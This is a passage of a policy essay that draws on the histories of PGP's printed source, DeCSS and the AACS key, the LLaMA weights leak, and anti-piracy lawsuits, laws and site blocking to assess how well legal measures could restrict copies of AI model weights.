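The small model needs more than 200 times as many pages as PGP 5.0, and the large one more than 30,000 times as many. Correcting the scanned pages would take more work than scanning them. At Nijssen's best rate of half an hour per 100 pages, correcting the large model would take a million hours, or about 500 people working for a year. Proofreaders couldn't speed this up by spotting errors from context, as a programmer can with "cib", because a string of weights means nothing to a reader.

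A modern office scanner that reads 100 pages a minute could scan the small model in ten days. Denser printing would help even more. In *Re: Comments on PGP5.0 OCR* (August 1997), Back proposed filling the books with two-dimensional barcodes instead of text. If a printer can reliably place 200 dots to the inch over an area of 7 by 10 inches, a page has 2.8 million dots. At one bit per dot, with about 30 per cent set aside for correcting errors, it holds roughly 250 kilobytes, a hundred times as much as a page of characters. The small model would then need 14,000 pages, a little over twice the length of PGP 5.0, and the large one would need 2 million.

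A determined group could therefore print and scan a small model, but people could not read the result, and readability was the reason for using paper. When someone suggested barcodes, a reply in *Re: Schneier's source code* (1994) warned that material people could not easily read unaided might run into trouble, and recommended a pleasant typeface with checksums instead. PGP's defenders could point to thousands of pages that programmers did read, to check for mistakes and learn how the program worked. A book of weights would have no such readers, whether it was printed in characters or in dots, because even researchers who study weights do so by running calculations on them.

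The paper exemption was also a choice officials made when they wrote the encryption rules. A rule for model weights could cover every medium from the start, and few authors or librarians would object.

Anyone wanting to get weights out of the country would upload them, as Goen did with PGP in 1991, so the number of pages needed to print a trillion-weight model is poor evidence that export controls on weights would work. The page count mainly means that opponents of the controls couldn't embarrass the government as they did in the 1990s, when they showed that the same code could be legally exported as a book but not as a file.

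## Ordering copies removed: DeCSS and the leaked LLaMA weights

The encryption rules did little about copies already in circulation. Film studios faced that problem from October 1999, when DeCSS, a program for unscrambling DVDs, appeared on the internet. They wrote to website operators, sued some of them, and won court orders against posting the program or linking to it.

### How one key opened every DVD

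A film on a DVD is an ordinary video file that the studio has scrambled. The underlying format, MPEG, is public, and software for playing it is widely available, as the computer scientist David Touretzky explained in a court declaration (Touretzky (2001), *Dr. Touretzky Decl. in Support of Def. Bunner's Mo. for Sum. Judgment*). The studios therefore depended entirely on the scrambling, the Content Scramble System (CSS). They adopted it in 1996 and began selling DVDs early the next year. Hundreds of manufacturers licensed CSS and had to keep the technology secret and build machines that played discs but did not copy them.

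Every licensed player had to open every DVD, although different manufacturers held different keys. According to Schneier (1999), in *DVD Encryption Broken*, each disc therefore carried about 400 copies of the key that unscrambled its film, each locked with a different player key. Anyone who learned a single player key could use it to open any DVD.

Xing, a subsidiary of the software company RealNetworks, made a DVD player for computers and failed to disguise the key inside it. A small group of hackers found the key and used it to get the unscrambling key from a disc. The disc also held copies of the unscrambling key locked with other players' keys, so the hackers could guess a player key and check whether it unlocked one of those copies. The Register (1999) reported that they claimed to have found more than 170 player keys this way. Disc makers could have left the copy locked with Xing's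 key off future discs, but leaving out 170 more would have stopped a great many customers' players from playing those discs.

CSS keys were only 40 bits long, the same as in exportable browsers of the time. Schneier saw no reason for the limit, since the NSA had no need to watch encrypted films. The cipher was also badly designed, and *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (Stevenson, November 1999) showed that its weaknesses made the player keys unnecessary.

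Schneier thought even a strong cipher would have failed, because a computer that plays a film must at some point hold both the key and the unscrambled film, and a skilled user can extract either. A company that hosts its AI model avoids this problem because users receive only the model's answers.

The hackers' program, DeCSS, took up about 60 kilobytes and saved an unscrambled copy of a film to the user's hard drive. Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian member of the group, posted it on 6 October 1999. He said he had wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, which had no licensed player. But the program ran on Windows, and the New York judge who later heard the studios' case did not believe Linux had been the only purpose.

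Copying a film was still slow. Kaplan (2000), *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*, describes how the studios' expert unscrambled *Sleepless in Seattle* in 20 to 45 minutes, compressed it to 650 megabytes, and spent 10 to 20 hours matching the sound to the picture. Swapping the result for a copy of *The Matrix* took about six hours on a university network. Transferring a file of that size over a telephone modem would have taken more than a day. The studios were suing over a threat that would grow as connections improved.

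### Letters, links and mirrors

The studios' lawyers learned of DeCSS on 25 October. In November they sent 66 letters to website operators and hosting companies, and about 25 of the sites came down, according to the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association, Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004). But the number of sites grew. By 27 December the industry had counted at least 118 web pages, in 11 states and 11 countries, that had carried the program or linked to it, and about 93 of them still did.

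Eight studios sued in New York in January 2000 under the anti-circumvention rule, which covers anyone who offers a tool like DeCSS to the public. Their main target was Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*. Judge Kaplan quickly ordered Corley to stop posting DeCSS. Corley complied, but he kept a list of links to other sites that had it and urged readers to post more copies. By July the list had nearly 500 entries. Openlaw's *DeCSS*, a page at Harvard, pointed out that the industry's own court papers also named many sites that had DeCSS.

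In August Kaplan banned the links as well. He held that a website operator broke the law by linking to the program if the operator knew it was there, knew that offering it was unlawful, and linked in order to spread it. The studios had to prove each of these points by clear and convincing evidence. Kaplan gave the example that someone who linked to the *Los Angeles Times* website would not be liable just because one of its pages happened to contain a copy of DeCSS. He expected the ban to matter mostly for foreign sites, since the studios could sue American ones directly.

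Corley's lawyers argued that the order was pointless because DeCSS was already all over the internet. Kaplan admitted that this troubled him, but he reasoned that accepting the argument would let anyone facing such an order defeat it by persuading other people to break the law too. He added that every day a popular site offered the program, somebody who did not yet have it might get it.

Kaplan also likened copying to two kinds of epidemic. Pirated books used to spread like illness from a poisoned well, which stops once somebody closes the well. DeCSS spread like a disease passed from person to person, since everyone who had it could pass on a perfect copy. Kaplan reasoned that the law had to act against people who distributed the program because it could do so little about those who already had it. Engineers often cite the same kind of spread as a reason not to bother with controls.

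Within four weeks of the order, *2600* had replaced its links with a plain list of more than 200 addresses for readers to paste into their browsers. Salon's *A bug in the legal code?* (2000) estimated that nine months of litigation had delayed readers by "about two seconds". An appeals court upheld the order in 2001, ruling that it targeted what DeCSS did rather than any idea it expressed.

### A secret that everyone knew

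The DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed CSS, brought a separate case in California. It argued that DeCSS contained its trade secrets, which someone had evidently obtained by reverse-engineering Xing's software in breach of the licence. Andrew Bunner, a part-time Linux user who had posted DeCSS, fought the case longest of the defendants.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. In January 2000, the trial judge ordered Bunner and the other defendants to remove DeCSS, fearing that thieves could otherwise destroy any trade secret by posting it quickly and widely. The Supreme Court of California held in *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003) that such an order did not violate free speech if the trade-secret claim was sound, and sent the case back to a lower court to check whether it was.

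In February 2004 the California Court of Appeal found that the evidence did not support the order. Programmers had been discussing how to break CSS since at least July 1999. By the first week of November, news sites were telling readers they could download DeCSS free, and nobody could show that Bunner had posted it before then. By the time the association sued, the people who most wanted the program could already get it, so forbidding Bunner to disclose it protected nothing. The association had tried to drop the case, but the court ruled anyway because the same question might come up again.

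The judges accepted that a secret might survive an obscure or short-lived posting online, and that whoever first took it could still owe damages after everyone else was free to copy it. Similarly, a company whose closed model leaked could sue the thief at any time, but it would have to act against anyone republishing the weights within days, before copies became common. Kaplan's order did not have this weakness, because the anti-circumvention rule applies to a tool whether or not it is secret.

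Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen, who wrote DeCSS, under a law against breaking into other people's data. According to InformationWeek's *Acquittal Of Norway DVD Hacker Upheld* (2003), they asked for a 90-day suspended sentence and the confiscation of his computer equipment. The Oslo district court acquitted him unanimously in January 2003, and an appeals court agreed that December, holding that he could freely copy DVDs he had bought. Prosecutors dropped the case on 5 January 2004, according to EDRi's *Norway* (2004). An American magazine still could not link to the program.

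### Haiku, primes and T-shirts

Protesters handed out disks outside the California courthouse and wore T-shirts with parts of the code on the back. Others tried to show that no clear line separates a program from a description of one. Touretzky collected their efforts in an online "Gallery of CSS Descramblers". Its best-known item, which Schoen (2004) wrote in 2001 and contributed anonymously, is a poem of 456 haiku explaining how to decrypt a DVD.

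Another version was a prime number, divisible only by 1 and itself. A computer stores any file as a string of bytes, which can be read as one very long number. Multiplying that number by 256 twice adds two empty bytes at the end, which can hold a small number without affecting the program before them. Mathematicians tried different small numbers until the result was prime. In one case they added 2,083, according to PrimePages' *illegal prime*. The result had more than a thousand digits, and Out-Law, a legal news service, asked whether publishing it would breach the court order.

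These versions were good publicity but did little to change the law. Kaplan had already accepted that code expresses ideas, and he restricted DeCSS because of what it did when run. The haiku wasn't needed for distribution either, since people could get working copies elsewhere.

A second fight followed in 2007 over AACS, the system that protected HD DVD and Blu-ray discs. The technology blog Freedom to Tinker explained that each player device had its own keys and that new discs could block leaked ones, a design informed by the failure of CSS. Early that year a hobbyist extracted a key that opened the discs then on sale. The 128-bit key fitted into 32 characters. The licensing body sent takedown notices in April. On 1 May the news-sharing site Digg removed posts containing the key, and users flooded the site with new ones until Digg's founder announced that it would stop removing them.

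The licensing body changed the key for new discs, and hobbyists soon extracted the replacement. Changing the key at least forced them to do new work, which the takedown notices never did. The licensing body could do this only because customers kept buying new discs. Someone who has downloaded a model needs nothing more from its developer, so the developer can't use a later release to restrict that copy.

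### Free players survived and companies closed

The lawsuits had more effect on businesses. 321 Studios, a Missouri company, sold popular programs for copying DVDs. In February 2004 Judge Susan Illston ruled that the programs violated the anti-circumvention rule, according to DWT's *U.S. District Court Enjoins 321 Studios* (2004). The company could no longer sell its copying software or afford to keep fighting in court, and it closed that August (Metz (2004), *DVD XCopy Maker Shuts Doors*).

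RealNetworks, Xing's parent company, released a more cautious product, RealDVD, in September 2008. It copied a disc to the buyer's hard drive but kept the copy protected so that the buyer could not pass it on, according to Manifest Technology. The studios and the DVD Copy Control Association sued at once. A judge stopped sales within weeks and issued a longer-lasting order in August 2009. The Los Angeles Times (2009) judged that the order also made it nearly impossible for RealNetworks to build a planned home jukebox for films. By then, anyone had been able to make unrestricted copies at no charge for almost ten years.

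VLC, a free video player from the volunteer project VideoLAN, had a very different history. It plays scrambled DVDs without a CSS licence, as one of its leading developers confirmed in Computerwoche's *Video Player's DVD-Copying Feature May Run Afoul of MPAA*. VideoLAN Wiki's *Is VLC legal in all countries?* gives the answer "Probably not", but adds that there have been no court cases over the player. In 2013, Slashdot's *13 Years After DeCSS Case, Congressional IT Endorses VLC* reported that technical staff in the US Congress were recommending it.

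In 1999 Schneier predicted that legal threats would keep DVD decryption on hackers' websites and out of free software such as Linux. He was partly right. A commenter on the Slashdot story described having to install the decryption component separately on several versions of Linux, although some versions included it. That extra step is a small example of how legal threats can reduce access to software.

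By the three standards, the orders did not come close to denial and caused almost no delay. Keeping CSS secret had given the studios more than two and a half years of protection, from the first DVDs until October 1999, before any judge was involved. The orders kept copying programs off shop shelves, which probably reduced casual copying, though nobody in these cases measured by how much. VLC's popularity suggests that the orders did little to stop people from watching DVDs on unlicensed software.

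The closest equivalent of 321 Studios in AI would be a company that runs a banned model for paying customers. Because it would have an address, a bank account and a lot to lose, it would probably obey a court order, as MacCarthy expects. But the order would probably do as little about private copies as Kaplan's order did.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models in four sizes, with up to 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply for the weights if they agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another's computers instead of from a central server. Someone else proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own page for the model, supposedly to save Meta the cost of sending out the files.

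Together the four models had about 118 billion weights. At two bytes each, they took up 236 gigabytes, about four million times the size of DeCSS. The leak spread despite its size because enough people had fast connections and large disks. Most of them did not need a data centre to run a model, either. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that could run the smallest model on a laptop.

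Meta responded with takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, including one to the code-sharing site GitHub around 20 March. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, report that the company gave up as copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices. Torrents of the weights stayed available throughout.

Meta soon had less reason to care about the leaked copies. In July 2023, less than five months after the leak, it published a successor, Llama 2, which almost anyone could download and use commercially. That made the leaked models outdated, and companies such as Moonshot have since chosen to publish far stronger ones.

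LLaMA is a poor test of how far a determined company could suppress leaked weights, since Meta tried for only a short time and then released something better. But restricting the model to approved researchers delayed everyone else by about a week. Meta's licence does seem to have had some effect on businesses. Researchers at Berkeley trained a substitute, OpenLLaMA, largely so that people could use such a model commercially without breaking Meta's terms, and they had released a preliminary version by May.

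### Takedown notices need a copyright owner

Anyone who sends an American takedown notice must state that they act for the copyright owner and believe in good faith that the owner has not authorised the copy. A host that removes the file promptly avoids liability. If the person who posted the file objects, the host can restore it after about two weeks unless the owner sues. Once people contested Meta's notices, Meta could have kept the files down only by going to court, where it would have had to show that it owned a copyright in the weights.

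Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright could protect model weights. American copyright protects human authorship, and a training program sets each weight automatically. Engineers choose the data and the method, but nobody decides that a particular weight should be 0.1 rather than 0.2. The US Copyright Office compares a person who prompts an image generator to a customer who gives instructions to a commissioned artist, which doesn't make the customer the author of the picture. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to developers, whose control over individual weights is at least as remote. They add that copyright does not cover a procedure or method of operation, and that weights arguably fall into that category.

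Courts grant copyright in object code even though people cannot read it. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different, because object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas weights are not translated from any human-written text. A developer could claim instead that its training data is a creative compilation, but most developers collect whatever they can find online and own little of it. The small program that runs the model probably does have copyright protection, but this hardly helps the developer, because users can run the weights with a different program.

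No court had settled the question when Henderson and Lemley wrote, and they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its rules on responsible use. If they are right, the anti-circumvention rule would not help a developer that encrypted its weights either, because it covers only measures that protect copyrighted works.

A simpler obstacle for open-weight models is that a company that invites the public to download and share its model has authorised the copies, and usually wants more of them. The studios pursued DeCSS for years because they believed it would cost them money. If a government decided that a published Chinese model was dangerous, the only party that might own a copyright in it would be the company that published it.

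According to Reason, Charles Duan of the R Street Institute suggested that officials could seize the copyright in 3D-printed gun designs and then sue anyone who distributed them. Duan considered this a terrible idea because officials could use the same method against news they disliked. The method might not work for model weights, because they may not be protected by copyright.

### Songs inside the weights

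People other than the developer may own part of what the weights contain. A model sometimes memorises parts of its training material closely enough to reproduce them, and composers and writers argue that the weights then contain a copy of their work. They have not agreed to its release, so their claim does not depend on whether the developer consented.

GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists in Germany, has won twice with this argument at the Munich I Regional Court. In November 2025 the court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and that storing them in the weights counted as copying. On 31 July 2026 the court ruled against Suno, whose model generates music. Suno can appeal, but GEMA can enforce parts of the ruling in the meantime if it deposits security.

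GEMA's testers had no access to Suno's weights. They typed in a song's lyrics, its title and a description of its style, but nothing about the melody, and asked for music 4 to 176 times per song. According to *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?*, an analysis for software engineers, they submitted one result for each of six works, including "Rasputin", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". The court found the original melodies and harmonies recognisable in the results. Because the testers had not supplied those melodies and harmonies, the court concluded that the weights must contain them, and that the model files on German servers were themselves unlawful copies.

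Chance is a weak explanation for six well-known tunes, each matched to its own lyrics, although picking the best of 176 attempts does make a chance resemblance more likely, and Suno may well argue this on appeal. It is harder to decide whether a file "contains" a song that comes out only once in many tries. The court limited its findings to these works and two versions of the model, and stated that not every model memorises its training data.

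Suno lost even though it had copied the songs for training in the United States, because the court applied German law to the files stored in Germany. By the same reasoning, a German composer could demand that a download site remove an open-weight model that had memorised a song, even if the developer was Chinese and wanted it shared freely. The order would bind hosts and businesses in Germany, much as Kaplan's bound *2600*, but it would not remove copies already downloaded.

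American developers would struggle to use the argument themselves. Henderson and Lemley point out that if a company claimed copyright in its weights because they store protected works, it would be admitting what the owners of those works allege against it.

Controlling dangerous models through the Munich route depends on luck. GEMA has to test each model and find its members' songs in it, and it may prefer a licence fee to a removal. A developer can also retrain the model without the songs. GEMA would have no claim over a model that was very good at breaking into computer networks but had memorised none of its members' songs.

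## Acting against file-sharing services and users: what it did to copying

A takedown notice removes only one copy from one website, and by 2000 people were swapping songs by the million. So the record companies, and later the film studios, sued the services that helped people find files, then the people who shared them, and finally those people's internet providers. The magazine Reason calls the campaign a spectacular failure, and points out that fans of The Pirate Bay, a Swedish file-sharing site, celebrated its fifteenth anniversary in 2018, twelve years after the first police raid on it. Economists who measured ordinary users' behavior found larger effects than this suggests, though these often did not last.

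### Why each service was harder to sue than the last

Shawn Fanning launched Napster in June 1999. A user picked a folder of songs to share, and the program sent a list of them to Napster's server. Anyone who wanted a song searched this central index for users who had it, then downloaded it directly from one of their computers. Napster never held the songs, but the record companies argued that running the index made it responsible. In February 2001 the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed that Napster could be liable, both because it knowingly helped its users to infringe copyright (contributory liability) and because it stood to profit from infringement that it had the power to stop (vicarious liability). Napster could not meet a court order to block every infringing song, and it shut down that July.

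Napster's index had made the service convenient but also vulnerable to lawsuits, so its successors did without one. Grokster's program passed searches between users' computers, so the company had no list from which to delete a song and could say that it did not know what any particular user was copying. It could also cite a 1984 Supreme Court ruling in favour of Sony, whose Betamax video recorder could be used to copy television programmes unlawfully. The court held that Sony was protected as the seller because people could also use the recorder lawfully, to record a programme and watch it later.

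In 2005 the Supreme Court got around both defences by holding that a company is liable if it actively encourages infringement, however its software works. As Justice Sotomayor later summarised the evidence in a separate opinion in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), Grokster and a similar company had advertised to people who used earlier infringing services, had declined to filter out infringing files, and earned more the more people used their software. Because this inducement rule depends on a company's intent, a company cannot escape it by redesigning its network. Proving intent takes time, though. LimeWire, another decentralised program, kept operating until 2010, when a New York court held that its maker had induced infringement and ordered it to stop.

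BitTorrent, the system later used to spread the leaked LLaMA weights, came out in 2001. People had to queue for popular files on older networks, but BitTorrent delivers them faster because everyone who downloads a file also uploads it. The program has many lawful uses, so its makers did not need to encourage piracy. People who wanted a pirated film went to separate websites that listed torrents, the small files that tell the program what to fetch. The Pirate Bay, which opened in 2003, became the largest of these sites. It stored no films and was outside the reach of American courts. *Piracy, Music and Movies* (Adermon and Liang, 2010) recounts that Swedish police confiscated The Pirate Bay's servers in 2006 and a Swedish court found four of its operators guilty in April 2009, but the site kept running.

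Most users did not end up on networks that nobody can close, though engineers often tell this history as a steady advance towards them. According to a survey cited in *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018), only 2 per cent of Germans who used unlicensed film and television services in 2011 relied mainly on BitTorrent, while 80 per cent relied mainly on cyberlockers and streaming sites. A cyberlocker is an online storage company to which people upload films and then post the links. A streaming site collects thousands of these links so that visitors can watch a film at once.

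Cyberlockers were easier to use than BitTorrent, but they put the films back on a few companies' servers, where police could seize them. The largest, Megaupload, held about 25 million gigabytes and was at one point the thirteenth most visited site on the internet, ahead of Netflix, according to *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2013). The US Justice Department shut it down on 19 January 2012, and within three days none of its files were available.

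### Suing the users

The American record companies began suing individual file-sharers in 2003 and stopped bringing new mass suits in 2008. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, so sharing even a small collection could in theory ruin someone. The companies could never sue more than a tiny fraction of file-sharers, and relied on the suits to deter the rest.

The threat of lawsuits had some effect on piracy. Adermon and Liang describe two studies of the first lawsuits, in which piracy among Americans fell after the record companies announced that they would sue file sharers and rose again after a later announcement implied that only major offenders were in danger. The studies disagreed about sales. One found that piracy hurt popular albums and helped less popular ones, while the other found that it hurt only less popular ones. Another early study, by Bhattacharjee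 and colleagues, found that the lawsuits reduced the number of pirated songs on offer but left a substantial number available. In 2026 the Supreme Court stated as common ground that suing individual infringers "does little to stem the tide".

### What internet providers must do after *Cox v. Sony*

An internet provider can cut off a file-sharer's connection, so the record companies hired the firm MarkMonitor to spot infringing uploads and downloads. MarkMonitor traced them to an IP address, the number that identifies a connection. Over about two years, it sent 163,148 notices to Cox, an American provider with some six million subscribers. Cox could match each address to an account, but not to a particular person in a household or coffee shop.

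Cox sent warnings, then suspended connections until the customer responded, and after 13 notices it considered ending the service. It ended only 32 accounts for infringement in those two years. Sony and the other record companies contrasted this with the hundreds of thousands Cox cut off for unpaid bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement identified to it. Both figures come from the parties' own briefs. Cox's figure would presumably count a customer who had learned to hide his downloads as one who had stopped.

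A jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion, but on 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed the finding of contributory liability. It held that a service provider is liable for a customer's infringement only if the provider intended people to use the service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement, as Grokster did, or sold a service with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Continuing to serve particular customers while knowing that they infringe is not enough.

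In practice, American copyright law now requires very little of internet providers. They must not promote piracy or build a service for it, but they need not disconnect anyone. Providers can still be vicariously liable, although the appeals court had already rejected that claim against Cox because the company did not profit directly from the infringement. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act offered providers protection from such suits if they had a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate cases. Sotomayor, who agreed that Cox should win but for narrower reasons, objected that providers no longer need that protection. Under the majority's rule, a provider could sell a connection to a customer who said that another company had just cut him off for piracy.

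The record companies have since dropped similar suits against other providers. Van der Sar reports in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit* that the provider RCN has asked a New Jersey court to dismiss what it calls the only remaining suit. Piracy continues, and Sotomayor wrote that Cox still receives thousands of notices a day.

### Frightening users: Sweden and France

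Comparing piracy before and after a new law is misleading, because piracy and sales also change with the seasons, the economy and the speed of people's connections. Economists therefore look for a comparison group that the law did not affect. If Swedish internet traffic falls by 10 per cent while Norwegian traffic rises by 5 per cent, they attribute a drop of roughly 15 per cent to the Swedish law. This works only if traffic in the two countries would have followed the same trend without the law.

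From 1 April 2009, copyright owners in Sweden who had evidence of infringement from an IP address could ask a court to order the internet provider to name the customer. Illegal downloads can't be counted directly, so Adermon and Liang measured traffic through the exchanges where providers' networks meet, and used Norway and Finland for comparison. Swedish traffic dropped by 40 per cent on the first day. It was 22.5 per cent lower than expected from the comparison over the first three months, and 14.3 per cent lower over the next three. In the last quarter of the year the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Adermon and Liang assumed that about half of Swedish traffic had been piracy. If so, the 18 per cent fall in traffic over the first six months means that piracy fell by about a third.

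*Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014), the final version of the study, estimates that traffic fell by 16 per cent and music sales rose by 36 per cent in the first six months, after which both effects almost disappeared. The earlier version found no clear effect on DVD or cinema sales. Adermon and Liang attribute the rebound to weak enforcement. Several large providers started destroying the records that linked addresses to customers, and by October 2010 no copyright owner had obtained a name, because every case was under appeal. Swedes had apparently expected the law to catch people and then noticed that it did not. The law also came into force during the Pirate Bay trial, so the study cannot separate their contributions to the initial scare.

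Under France's HADOPI law, the holder of an internet account received an email for a first infringement and a registered letter for a second. After a third within a year, a judge could suspend the account for up to a month. In *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014) compared iTunes music sales in France and five other European countries from July 2008 to May 2011. They concluded that the law had raised French sales by 22 to 25 per cent. For single songs, this meant about 491,000 sales a week instead of 401,000.

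French sales pulled ahead in the spring of 2009, when parliament was debating the law and newspapers were covering it heavily. The law took effect that October, the first warnings went out in September 2010, and no one had been penalised by the time the data ended. If the law caused the increase, people were reacting to news of it. Danaher and colleagues found some evidence that the law raised sales in the kinds of music people bought. Sales rose by about 30 per cent for rap and hip hop, which the French pirated most, but only 7 per cent for classical, jazz and other styles that they pirated little. However, the differences between styles could have been due to chance.

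The gap between France and the other countries seemed to narrow towards the end of the study period, but Danaher and colleagues could not tell statistically whether it had. Their data therefore neither confirm nor rule out Aguiar and colleagues' description of the French effect as fading after six months, like the Swedish one. Danaher and colleagues estimated that the law brought in an extra €13.8 million a year on iTunes, against reported running costs of about €12 million. The study did not cover physical discs, which still made up four-fifths of French music sales, so this comparison is weak evidence of whether the law was worth its cost.

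### Closing one site: Megaupload and kino.to

Because Megaupload closed in every country at once, Danaher and Smith compared countries that had used it heavily with countries that had used it less. In December 2011, nearly 17 per cent of internet users in Spain visited Megaupload or its sister site, against less than 2 per cent in the United States. If the closure led pirates to buy legally, digital film sales should have grown most in countries like Spain, and they did. Danaher and Smith estimate that, across 12 countries, the closure raised the studios' digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent over the next 18 weeks.

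This gain was modest. Digital sales, rentals and subscriptions together made up 7 per cent of consumer spending on films worldwide in 2012, so an increase of this size would add about half a per cent to the total. The closure may also have hurt some films. According to Aguiar and colleagues, box-office takings fell for films that opened in few cinemas, probably because pirates had been recommending them to friends.

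The results were less favourable when police closed the German streaming site kino.to. They raided it on 8 June 2011 and arrested its managers, some of whom later received prison sentences of up to four and a half years. Aguiar and colleagues had the complete web-browsing records for that year of 5,000 people in Germany and 5,000 each in France, Italy and Britain, where hardly anyone used the site. Kino.to had received 79 per cent of German visits to pirate streaming sites before the raid, but its former users cut their visits to pirate sites by only about 27 per cent afterwards. Averaged over all the Germans in the sample, five in six of whom had never used kino.to, the reduction was 4.5 per cent.

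The Germans did not visibly turn to legal films either. They made no more visits than before to cinema websites, licensed online services or Amazon's DVD pages. Browsing records can't show every purchase, but they would probably have shown a large shift. Over the next six months, a site that had been a distant second took about a third of the pirate market, a new one called kinoX.to took another third, and 17 smaller sites shared the rest. The next raid would have had to hit many more sites to achieve as much.

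The publicity also backfired. People who had never used kino.to but read a news story about its closure increased their visits to other pirate sites by about 35 per cent. The increase was mainly among readers of articles that named alternative sites or said that users had little to fear from the law. This suggests that the articles themselves played a part, although their readers may already have been curious about piracy. Nearly half of the stories that people in the sample read mentioned alternatives.

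The two closures differed in ways that may explain the results. Megaupload stored the films itself, and closing it took those copies offline. A few days later two large competitors, Filesonic and Fileserve, stopped letting people download files that others had uploaded, and many more cyberlockers followed, so one raid in effect closed several sources. Kino.to mostly linked to films on other companies' servers. The films stayed online after the raid, and a new site only had to link to them again.

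### Blocking one site and blocking fifty-three

A government that cannot reach a foreign site's servers can still order its own internet providers to block the site. The site stays online for users in other countries. The Technology Policy Institute's *The Effectiveness of Site Blocking as an Anti-Piracy Strategy* concedes that technologically sophisticated users inside the country can also reach it, for instance through a VPN, which makes their connection appear to come from elsewhere.

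British courts ordered the blocking of one site, The Pirate Bay, in 2012, 19 sites in 2013 and 53 more in 2014. *Website Blocking Revisited* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2016) used monthly records on more than 50,000 British internet users to study the 2014 round. It grouped people by how often they had visited the blocked sites before the order. If blocking works, frequent visitors should change their habits more than people who seldom or never visited.

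Blocking The Pirate Bay barely reduced total piracy and did not increase the use of legal services. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, found that its users switched to other pirate sites and VPNs. Blocking 19 sites significantly reduced piracy and increased visits to paid streaming services. A later block of 53 sites reduced piracy again, and affected users visited legal subscription sites 7 to 12 per cent more. The paper attributes the difference to the effort of finding a replacement. Users can easily replace one familiar site, but when dozens are blocked they have to search for a new one, learn how it works and decide whether to trust it.

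Pirates who gave up in 2014 probably had better legal services to turn to than pirates had in 2012, since Netflix had reached Britain only in January 2012, a few months before the Pirate Bay block. The British results therefore can't fully separate the effect of blocking more sites from the effect of better legal services.

| Action | Compared with | Effect on piracy | Effect on legal use or sales |
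|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden makes it easier to identify file-sharers, 2009 | Norway and Finland | Internet traffic down 16% for six months, then almost no effect | Music sales up 36% for six months, then almost no effect |
| France debates and adopts warnings, 2009 | Five European countries | Not measured directly | iTunes sales up 22–25% over two years |
| US closes Megaupload, 2012 | Countries that used it less | Not measured directly | Digital film revenue up 6.5–8.5% over 18 weeks |
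| Germany closes kino.to, 2011 | France, Italy and Britain | Visits down 4.5% overall, 27% among its users | No clear change |
| Britain blocks one site, 2012 | People who used it less | Little change | No change |
| Britain blocks 53 sites, 2014 | People who used them less | Down | Legal subscription use up 7–12% |

Later work from other countries fits the British pattern. Complete Music Update's *New study says web-blocking drives people from piracy to legit sites* (2024) reports that blocking raised legal viewing in India by 8.1 per cent in 2019 and 3.1 per cent in 2020, and in Brazil by 5.2 per cent in 2021. Some users again moved to pirate sites that were still open. Other researchers found a smaller benefit, with internet traffic falling after blocking but television viewing rising only marginally, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research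 Finds*. How quickly courts act and how easily users get round a block probably matter too. *When Does Website Blocking Actually Work?* (Herps, Watters and colleagues, 2025) compares these factors across four Southeast Asian jurisdictions.

Policy analysts disagree about whether website blocking is worthwhile. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that wants Congress to adopt it, argues that blocking cuts visits to pirate sites and moves users to legal ones, and that experience has disproved critics' warnings from a decade ago. *The Benefits and Costs of Website-Blocking Legislation* (Marcus, Bogucki and Griffith, 2026) reviews recent European laws and is much less favourable. It cites their "apparently limited effectiveness", the risk of blocking lawful sites by mistake, and the costs to network operators. The two positions can be reconciled, because a 5 or 10 per cent increase in legal viewing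 is valuable to a film studio but may not justify blocking for a country whose providers have to maintain the blocks and whose citizens sometimes lose access to lawful websites.

Much of the favourable evidence comes from one group of researchers with links to the industry. The international record companies' association paid Danaher to present the French results and write a simpler version of them. Studios supplied the Megaupload data but had no control over the findings. Danaher, Hersh and Smith (2025) disclose in *From Bootleg to Binge*, a paper on the closure of a Brazilian pirate site, that the group's research centre at Carnegie Mellon University also receives unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association. These links are a reason for caution, but the same researchers also published the finding that blocking The Pirate Bay had failed, which their funders are unlikely to have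 welcomed.

### Enforcement or cheap streaming

Long-run music sales give some support to the common belief that lawsuits achieved nothing and that Spotify and Netflix reduced piracy by offering something better. Worldwide sales of recorded music fell by 30 per cent between 1999 and 2009, according to Adermon and Liang. In that decade the record companies closed Napster, beat Grokster in court and sued thousands of their own customers. Sales began to grow again only in the mid-2010s, as paid streaming spread.

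The Swedish data show the effects of both the law and streaming. The country's internet traffic fell by 40 per cent in a day, which no streaming service could have caused, so the law must have frightened people. Streaming explains more of what happened afterwards. By the end of 2009 traffic had recovered and the boost to CD sales had faded, but digital music sales were still about twice what Adermon and Liang would have expected without the law. They suggest that some Swedes tried services such as Spotify because of the law and kept using them out of habit. The overall effect on music sales could still fade because digital sales were less than a fifth of physical sales that year.

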